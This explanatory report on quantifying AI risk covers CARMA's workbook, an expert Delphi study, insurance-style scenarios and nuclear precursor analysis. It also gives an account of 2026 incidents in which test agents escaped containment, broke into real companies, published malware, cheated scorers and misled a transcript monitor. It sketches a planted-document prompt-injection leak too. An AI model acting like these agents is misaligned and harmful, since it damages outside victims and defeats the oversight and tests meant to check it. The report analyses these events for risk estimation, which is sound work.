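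The published bands also contain some apparent errors. In most rows, $10 million of damage corresponds to one death, but in band 4 it is $1 million, so the $40 billion there was probably meant to be $400 billion. The job-loss column drops from 12 million people in band 4 to 15,000 in band 5. To help assessors judge likelihood, CARMA lists rolling a double six three times in a row as one example of something that happens between once in 100 and once in 1,000 attempts, but the actual probability is one in 46,656. An assessor who relied on that example would choose a likelihood at least 46 times too high.

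### A data leak and a loss of control

One of CARMA's examples is an agent that looks things up in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the agent adds it to the store. Later, while answering a routine question, the agent retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

CARMA gives no figures for this pathway, so suppose the assessor estimates that, for one company over one year, there is a 50% chance that somebody plants such a document, a 40% chance that the agent then retrieves it, a 25% chance that the agent obeys it, and a 10% chance that the resulting leak costs at least $10 million. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, or one in 200. The leak therefore has severity 1 and risk level 3.

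The 90% of leaks that cost less than $10 million are left out because they fall below the lowest severity band. A company losing $3 million a year to many small leaks would have nothing to enter. But the workbook is for assessing an AI system's effect on society, so the assessor could add up the losses of everyone who uses the agent. If 1,000 companies each lost $3 million a year, the total would be $3 billion, which has severity 2. That loss would be almost certain, so its risk level would be 5. The rating of an ordinary security flaw therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor counts one company or all of them.

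One of CARMA's severity 4 examples for loss of control is a system that improves too fast for people to oversee and causes devastating cyberattacks worldwide before they shut it down. Suppose the assessor estimates a 20% chance that the system has the necessary abilities, a 2% chance that it would then act this way, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail, and a 10% chance that the damage reaches severity 4. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in 25,000, which corresponds to risk level 4.

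The assessor can enter several outcomes for the same pathway. If the damage has a 0.1% chance of reaching severity 6 instead of 10%, the overall probability is one in 2.5 million. That outcome is a hundred times less likely, but its risk level is 6.

#### The report card

When the assessor has finished, the workbook produces a report card that shows the highest risk level in each of the ten groups and for the whole system. CARMA uses the maximum so that milder scenarios can't offset a serious one, as they would in an average. The card also sorts the scenarios into six kinds of societal breakdown, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or of government.

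The maximum can hide the data leak from a manager who reads only the card. CARMA's taxonomy puts data management in a group called "agency", along with autonomy. If the assessor also enters the loss-of-control scenario under autonomy, the card shows 6 for agency whether the leak has risk level 0, 3 or 5. The leak still appears in the workbook's other two outputs, a grid counting the scenarios by likelihood and severity, and a full log of the scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

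CARMA recommends having the members of a team make separate estimates and discuss any large differences. The workbook then uses the highest remaining estimate. This is meant to prevent underestimation, but it makes the result depend on team size. If each member's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one likelihood band, and discussion doesn't narrow the differences, the highest of five estimates will be too high by a factor of about 15 on average, and the highest of ten by a factor of about 35. Errors of this size may be acceptable in a warning system but would badly distort a budget.

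Nobody appears to have tested whether two teams would give the same system similar ratings. When CARMA published the method, the workbook was an early version that users had only begun to try, and CARMA left studies of consistency for later. Experts who reviewed the method suggested giving assessors calibration exercises first. On its project page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, CARMA acknowledges that subjective probabilities could make assessments inconsistent and warns that the ready-made categories and examples could anchor assessors. In that case, two teams might agree only because they had read the same examples.

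### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT. The researchers asked 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three.

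For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as permanent authoritarian rule or a total surveillance state. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world where governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

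Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
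| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | At least 5% |

The intervals measure how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

The experts thought pragmatic efforts would help with every risk, but that the chance of catastrophe would remain at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system. The study therefore gives little idea of what any particular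 policy would achieve.

#### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, partly through a public form where experts could nominate themselves. In the two recruitment channels where they could track responses, they invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Specialists may take their own subject more seriously than others do.

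The scale's wording is a bigger problem. Equating $100 billion in losses with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, about a hundredth of the value US regulators use. The scale also describes financial losses of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who went by the dollar threshold could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who went by the phrase "economic collapse".

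The scale also does not require the harm to come from a single disaster. One participant wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the harm from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Someone who added them up could call the total a catastrophe, although it would not qualify as one under California's SB 53, which requires a single incident.

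Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap must come from the definition, because the tournaments asked about events that kill at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites. This is weak reassurance because the dispute is over whether a risk is 2% or 20%, which is also a factor of ten.

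The study is more useful for comparing risks than for its absolute percentages, because it used the same scale for all of them. But even the ranking depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 20th by average severity.

### Asking underwriters to price a story

In 2024 a US government insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. The scenario specified a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. This detail allowed the insurers to look up which properties and workers they covered in the area.

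Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI. They worry about what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. A public or private agency would write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency would combine their estimates with records of real events, publish the result and write the next scenario.

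Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Each new scenario moves one catastrophe from the third group to the second. If λ is the yearly frequency of a type of event and ξ is its average loss, the expected annual loss is

Σ λξ (observed) + Σ λξ (imagined).

An analyst who uses only past events leaves out most of the second sum. Suppose underwriters estimate that an imagined attack would happen once in 100 years and cost $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. If analysts who rely on past events account for a quarter of such risks, they underestimate this part of the loss by $150 million a year.

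The formula doesn't account for catastrophes nobody has imagined. Kaplan and Garrick would have given these an "other" row. Carpenter and colleagues leave them out and acknowledge that people who have written many scenarios might become overconfident about the ones they haven't thought of.

They also recognize that nobody can check the estimated loss from an event that never happens. In their model, the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. This assumption is optimistic, because underwriters with similar training and data could all err in the same direction.

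Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the frequency harder, because the chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that exact time is practically zero. The underwriters have to estimate the frequency of a broader class, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities, and then decide how typical the Atlanta example is. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, which would at least prevent the writers from setting the probability of their own stories.

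Their paper contains a proposal and a mathematical model, but no loss figures to compare with the Delphi results. An underwriter's estimate would be easier to use than an expert's 20% because it would give a frequency and a loss for a defined event. But Carpenter and colleagues note in a footnote that analysts can add up classes of events only if the classes don't overlap, which Kaplan and Garrick also required.

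### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing an AI company's model. The theft itself would cost the company $500 million, and there is a 10% chance that the thieves would then use the model in a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage.

The company's security team includes both losses, so it calculates an expected annual loss from theft of 2% × ($500 million + 10% × $10 billion), or $30 million. The misuse team estimates a 0.5% annual probability of an attack that uses the company's models and causes $10 billion in losses, however the attackers got access. It therefore calculates an expected annual loss of $50 million.

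Both estimates are correct, but the total is $60 million, not $80 million, because both teams counted attacks with a stolen model. Those attacks have a yearly probability of 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, and account for $20 million a year. The company can assign that $20 million in two ways.

| | Assign attacks to their origin | Assign attacks to the final harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | $30 million | $10 million |
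| Misuse | $30 million | $50 million |
| Total | $60 million | $60 million |

Both columns have the same total, but theft looks as important as misuse in one and a fifth as important in the other. A manager who divided the safety budget in proportion to the rows would spend very different amounts on preventing theft, depending on the column. It is better to ask how much a safeguard would reduce the total. Halving the chance of theft saves $15 million a year under either rule, because it halves both the $10 million from the theft itself and the $20 million from the attacks that follow.

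#### Why the 24 probabilities have no useful sum

The 18 risks rated above 10% each in the Delphi study already add up to more than 180%, so their sum can't be the probability of a catastrophe. It can't be the expected number of catastrophes either, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

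Some of the 24 risks also cause others. One is "competitive dynamics", which refers to developers racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. If a race led to the release of a model that helped terrorists kill two million people, that one event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure.

The combined probability depends on how much the risks overlap, so they can't be treated as independent either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if every catastrophe on the list also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would equal the published average for that risk, 21.5%. The averages are therefore consistent with any combined probability from 21.5% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn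 readers not to infer one.

A future study could ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe, then have them divide it among origins that don't overlap, so that the parts sum to the total. An expert who said 30% might assign 12 percentage points to misuse, 8 to misalignment, 3 to security flaws and 7 to everything else. The study would treat racing and weak regulation as conditions that raise or lower these numbers rather than as separate origins.

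### Adding the rows, taking the worst or keeping them apart

Once the rows are ready, an analyst can add up their expected losses, report only the worst row (as CARMA's card does for each group), or list every row separately in a profile. Changing the list of rows affects these three results very differently.

| Change to the list | Sum of expected losses | Worst row | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
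| Someone enters the same harm twice | Too high | No change | Both entries remain visible |
| Someone splits one scenario into ten | No change | Can fall | Ten smaller lines |
| A safeguard removes 19 of 20 equal risks | Falls by 95% | No change | 19 lines disappear |

The second change lets developers improve a system's rating without making it safer. In CARMA's grid, a one-in-500 chance of killing 40,000 people has risk level 6. If an assessor splits that scenario into ten versions, each targeting a different country, every version has a one-in-5,000 chance and risk level 5. The highest level falls by one, although the danger is the same.

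The third change leaves developers little reason to fix anything except the worst problem. A developer that eliminated 19 of 20 equally dangerous flaws would get the same rating as one that did nothing. The worst row is still a useful warning, because duplicate entries can't trigger it and a long list of minor problems can't hide it.

Adding expected losses across hazards gives safeguards proper credit, but one hazard with a very uncertain estimate can dominate the total, as misalignment did in the earlier example of a government's losses.

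A profile keeps that uncertainty in its own line. CARMA argues that a single number for a whole system loses critical information, although its report card also displays such a number. However, a profile may not show which of two systems is safer. If one leaks more data and the other is slightly more likely to escape control, someone has to decide how much each risk matters. Readers will also be tempted to add up the lines, so the profile should show which lines overlap.

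The best arrangement is probably a profile sorted by origin, with a subtotal for the rows that have reasonably good evidence. The analyst can also add up how often each row produces a loss above a given size, such as $1 billion, so that a row with enormous but very rare losses doesn't dominate. If one failure could cause losses in several rows at once, the analyst needs to model those rows together, because losses that are each below $1 billion could together exceed it.

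## What the 2026 agent break-ins show

In a profile of this kind, severe misalignment has the least evidence because no such disaster has happened. But there have been smaller failures, as in 2026, when AI agents from four developers broke into real companies' systems while taking hacking tests. If analysts can infer the frequency of large failures from small ones like these, they can base the severe misalignment row on more than opinion.

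Developers use such tests to measure how well a model can hack, and they switch off some safeguards so that the results show its full ability. The agents were supposed to attack only the targets in the test.

### The break-ins and the harm they did

The largest incident began in a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some got online on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its live systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

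The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 agents joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

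Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in August. Meta and Google then confirmed break-ins by their own models, as reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). All the incidents at these three developers happened in tests that one outside company, Irregular, had built or run, and in which a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open.

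| Agent | Break-in (2026) | Made public | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 30 July | Copied a company's user data and deleted records |
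| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 30 July | Published malicious software that 15 systems ran |
| Anthropic research model | April or later | 30 July | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Before August | 5 August | Exploited a flaw in a company's systems and reportedly changed them |
| Google's Gemini | May | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped |

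Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic explains that this incident had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

All of these events fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law.

### Three records of one event

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get into its database.

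Irregular could record this as a configuration error, and the security company could record it as an unauthorized intrusion. A safety researcher could record it as misaligned behaviour, because the agent noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet it had reached was fake, partly on the grounds that the systems gave the year as 2026.

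All three descriptions are accurate, and Anthropic changed which one it emphasized. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that its agents had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness. An analyst who had copied the July classification into a database would have recorded three configuration errors and no misalignment.

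The number of victims also varies by source. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology company Modal Labs said OpenAI's agent accessed its systems. OpenAI's report describes a break-in to one customer's application hosted by Modal and quotes Modal as saying that its platform was not compromised.

An analyst who sorts events by origin would enter the PyPI case once, under misalignment, and list the open connection as a contributing condition. Recording this condition matters because fixing it might be the easiest way to prevent a repeat.

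### Missing precautions or reckless agents

Many security practitioners think the incidents mainly show that AI companies neglected basic precautions. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that 30-year-old security principles still decide the outcome. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Anthropic's agents mostly got into the victims' systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

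Safety researchers have concentrated on what the agents did once they could reach real systems. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the agent more often acknowledged possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

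The two views emphasize different factors in the same product:

break-ins per year = containment failures per year × chance that an agent attacks after a failure.

Halving either factor halves the number of break-ins. Anthropic estimated the second factor by building a simulated version of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If those rates held outside the simulation, replacing the model would prevent more than half of such break-ins, while closing the connection would prevent nearly all of them. The security practitioners therefore have the better argument about what to fix first in the tests at Irregular.

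Their argument is weaker for OpenAI's case, because nobody had left a connection open and the agents found their own way out. The agents' persistence raised the first factor as well as the second, and this effect was strongest on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An analyst who estimates the two factors separately, using well-behaved agents for the first and reckless ones for the second, will underestimate the risk.

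A September 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, tried to reconcile the two views. It agrees with security practitioners that this is mainly a security problem and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it rejects the idea that companies only need to apply those methods. The essay argues that restraining an agent from the outside, which researchers call AI control, will get harder as agents improve, and that extra money would achieve more in control than in alignment. It also calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do.

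The essay acknowledges that its earlier analysis paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. However, it treats the incidents as evidence for its "continuity hypothesis", because rogue behaviour became obvious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. If that pattern continues, small failures will come early enough for people to prevent large ones.

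The timing of the discoveries gives this hypothesis only partial support. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic's own January break-in stayed hidden until August. These events became obvious only after somebody looked for them, and failures that nobody has found can't be counted as evidence against the hypothesis.

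The agents' poor concealment is also less reassuring than it looks. Greenblatt reports that they worked hard to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the output of a command. These trials were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This suggests that they left traces partly because they weren't trying to hide from human investigators, as a later model might.

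### How nuclear regulators use near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

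The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses such precursors systematically. Its analysts take an event at a plant, mark the parts that failed in a risk model of that reactor, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. The estimate has two factors:

disasters per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a disaster.

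Suppose a type of reactor has one precursor every ten years, and each precursor has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to core damage. We can then estimate one core damage event every 100,000 years, even if none has ever happened. The method is attractive for AI because precursors are common enough to count.

The Hugging Face attack had precursors. OpenAI's report describes an agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and a team at the company had noticed agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to and using an improvised message board. A monitoring alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had internet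 access again the next day.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. They were informative, but an analyst can't calculate how informative from this sequence alone, because it was chosen for how it ended. The analyst would also need to know how often similar signals appeared in other tests and led to nothing.

#### Updating on four break-ins

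Suppose an analyst at an AI company initially expects 0.1 break-ins a year and gives that estimate the weight of ten years' observation, as if the company had watched for ten years and seen one. Four break-ins then occur in one year. Under a standard Bayesian model for counts, the new estimate is the total number of events divided by the total number of years:

(1 + 4) / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.45 a year.

The estimate rises by a factor of about 4.5, and its 90% range moves from 0.005–0.30 to 0.18–0.83. But the new estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the starting estimate. It would be about 2 a year with a weight of one year, and 0.14 a year with a weight of 100 years. A ten-year weight seems generous, since agents have existed in anything like their present form for only a year or two.

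This update doesn't change the estimate of the second factor, the chance that a break-in becomes a catastrophe. Suppose the analyst thinks that chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Before the four events, the estimated frequency of catastrophe was between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 a year. Afterwards it is between about one in 22,000 and one in 220. Both ends have risen by the same factor, so the upper end is still 100 times the lower.

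None of the four break-ins became a catastrophe, but four are too few to show how likely that outcome is. If the chance were one in 100 per break-in, the probability of four harmless break-ins in a row would be 96%, and if it were one in 10,000, the probability would be 99.96%. The company would need about 300 harmless break-ins to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 100, and each of them would risk a catastrophe.

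Nuclear analysts can estimate the second factor because they know which safeguards remain after a valve sticks and have data on how often those fail. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps between an agent entering a company's database and a disaster that kills thousands of people. The agent would have to be willing to do something far more harmful than cheating on a test. The four cases at Anthropic provide little evidence about such willingness because the agents kept to their assigned exercises throughout.

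AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers: they can replay a real incident from a chosen point. Anthropic did this with its own incidents. Its research model had originally stopped when it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck, which a record of actual outcomes would not have shown.

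Reruns can also show which safeguards would have stopped an incident. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the break-ins it studied in depth, and that a separate check on its coding agent would have blocked two. These results help estimate how often similar break-ins would get past the defences in ordinary use. They don't apply to other kinds of attack, and models may behave differently in a simulation than in reality. In every simulated case where the newer models did harm, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was fake.

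### How many events were there?

The first factor is less certain than the calculation suggests, because people can count the same incidents in several ways. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying that Google's case is not "a materially separate incident", since it came from a problem already reported. The table shows how the count affects the update, using the same starting estimate but for the whole industry and leaving out the British case.

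| What counts as one event | Number | Updated estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each containment failure (OpenAI's and Irregular's) | 2 | 0.27 |
| Each developer affected | 4 | 0.45 |
| Each incident at each developer | 9 | 0.91 |

Irregular has a point if the question is how often test environments fail. Its misconfiguration was a shared cause, so nine entries would make such failures look far more frequent than they were. But each agent that reached a real system chose whether to attack, so the separate runs are useful evidence about the second factor in the containment formula. An analyst should count containment failures for the first factor and agents' responses for the second. Even the responses aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and OpenAI's 700 agents were encouraging each other.

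The number of opportunities for a break-in is just as hard to settle. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The final total of seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts came from activities with little chance of producing a break-in. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could reach outside systems.

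### Disclosure, detection and new models

Public records depend on what companies choose to disclose. Journalists first reported the incidents at Meta and Google. The Google incidents happened in May, and Irregular told the company about them in late July, but Google confirmed them only in September. The events began in January, but an analyst who dates them by disclosure would see none before 21 July and then a sudden wave. The AI Incident Database dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 July, a date its editors inferred from the victim's account.

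Selective disclosure could bias an estimate in either direction. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing events quiet, which makes the count too low. But once one company discloses an incident, others search their records and reporters ask questions, so several old incidents can come out at once. The companies that search hardest will also appear to have the worst agents. A developer may have no reported break-ins because its agents are careful or because it hasn't looked.

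Independent investigators can reduce this bias if they have enough access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview employees and examine transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. The investigation at OpenAI was narrower. It did not assess how well the company's safeguards worked, and it covered little outside 7 to 13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

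Better detection also makes trends misleading. Suppose a company used to notice one break-in in ten and saw one in ten years. After improving its monitoring, it notices eight in ten and sees four in a year. The recorded rate has risen fortyfold, but after correcting for detection, the true rate has risen fivefold, from one a year to five. The better monitoring exaggerated the increase, but it also showed that the old estimate was ten times too low.

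Four break-ins by last year's agents may also be a poor guide to how next year's will behave, because the models change. In one set of simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in almost none. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have removed some exercises in accepting failure and respecting boundaries from the training of Mythos 5. If its successors really are better behaved, the rate of 0.45 a year is too high for them. But more capable agents may do more damage in each break-in, even if the rate falls.

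Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. Applying the test rate to customers' agents could therefore overestimate their rate by the same factor. But customers run far more tasks than testers do, and some remove or weaken those protections, so a low rate per task could still produce many incidents.

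### Failures without a warning

Near-miss analysis works only for disasters that have near misses. An agent that misbehaves out of recklessness will usually do so many times on a small scale before it does something terrible. A model that deliberately waits until nobody can stop it might behave perfectly until then. The full estimate therefore has another term:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe + catastrophes per year without precursors.

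Suppose the analyst keeps the rate of 0.45 break-ins a year, gives each a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and puts the chance of a catastrophe without precursors at one in 10,000 a year. The total risk of catastrophe is then about one in 6,900 a year. If the company halves the number of break-ins, the total falls by only 16%, because the risk of a catastrophe without precursors stays the same. The analyst can't check the estimate of that risk by counting break-ins.

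Some failures in between do have precursors, but monitoring tends to miss them. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, after the event. In the PyPI case, which Anthropic considers its most concerning incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent had wrongly concluded that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

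Fewer recorded break-ins could mean that agents have become safer or that they have become better at misleading monitors. A developer can tell which only by testing its monitors against agents that are trying to mislead them.

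## Using a joint estimate to set limits and budgets

Companies and governments have to decide which AI models to release and which safeguards to pay for, even though nobody can count the failures that monitors miss. A joint estimate could help them decide how much total risk to accept and how to divide a limited budget between safeguards against different kinds of harm. Many easier decisions don't need one. For example, if an open internet connection lets test agents attack real companies and closing it costs almost nothing, it is worth closing whatever the chance of a catastrophe.

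### A reactor study with an unreliable total

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents. Touzet and colleagues describe it as the first to apply probabilities systematically to such accidents. The analysts used event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch at each safeguard that might work or fail. They combined these with fault trees, which start from a failed safeguard and work back to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused it.

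The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for 100 reactors. Its summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

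The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. WASH-1400 hadn't predicted it or examined a reactor of that design, but it had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the regulators' main concern. All three contributed to the accident, in which a stuck valve caused the leak. The accident made the study's method much more influential.

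The ranking of causes was therefore useful even though the total was unreliable, but this is only partly encouraging for AI. All the accidents in WASH-1400 ended in the same kind of harm, and many involved the same types of pumps and valves, so an error in the data would often shift many rows together and leave their order roughly the same. In a joint AI estimate, an error in the probability of misalignment mainly affects the misalignment row, so it changes the ranking as well as the total.

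In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. It later adopted a benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met the benchmark, the country could expect one such event about every 105 years.

The benchmark limits how often an intermediate event, core damage, may occur, so analysts can check it without estimating how much radiation would then escape or how many people would fall ill. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often thieves steal a model, or how often agents enter outside systems without permission. Both events can lead to several kinds of harm, though neither is itself a catastrophe, and their frequency is easier to estimate than that of a disaster.

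### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

The benchmark didn't replace older rules that reactors must meet regardless of probability. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, and the table shows how each combines such rules with probabilities.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must withstand a list of severe accidents, even if the worst single equipment failure happens at the same time | Estimating how often cores would be damaged, and the consequences |
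| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Rating other hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests, such as a severe recession | Estimating the loss that a bank should exceed on only, say, 5% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must show by measurement and testing that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Assessing new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |
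| Cybersecurity | Analysts score the severity of flaws, largely without regard to likelihood | Estimating losses in money with FAIR |

The last row, cybersecurity, fits the pattern poorly because a severity score doesn't guarantee anything. Yet cybersecurity is the industry in the table most like AI, since its attackers adapt and its products change quickly. The comparison shows that fixed requirements are common where engineers understand the physics, but it gives less reason to think that AI developers could meet similar ones.

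Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should eventually have to prove it. No industry in the table achieves that. Meeting a fixed requirement shows that a system can withstand the accidents on a list, and the reactor at Three Mile Island had a licence based on such a list before its accident. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can write a complete list for today's AI models, because the models can do too many things and sometimes find ways around rules.

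A fixed requirement is easier to meet when it applies to a model's surroundings, as the cap on an agent's transfers does, than when it applies to the model itself. A regulator could require that no agent in a hacking test has a route to the internet, and an inspector could check this before the test starts. The inspector would have caught the open connections at Irregular, but might have missed the way out that OpenAI's agents found.

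### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

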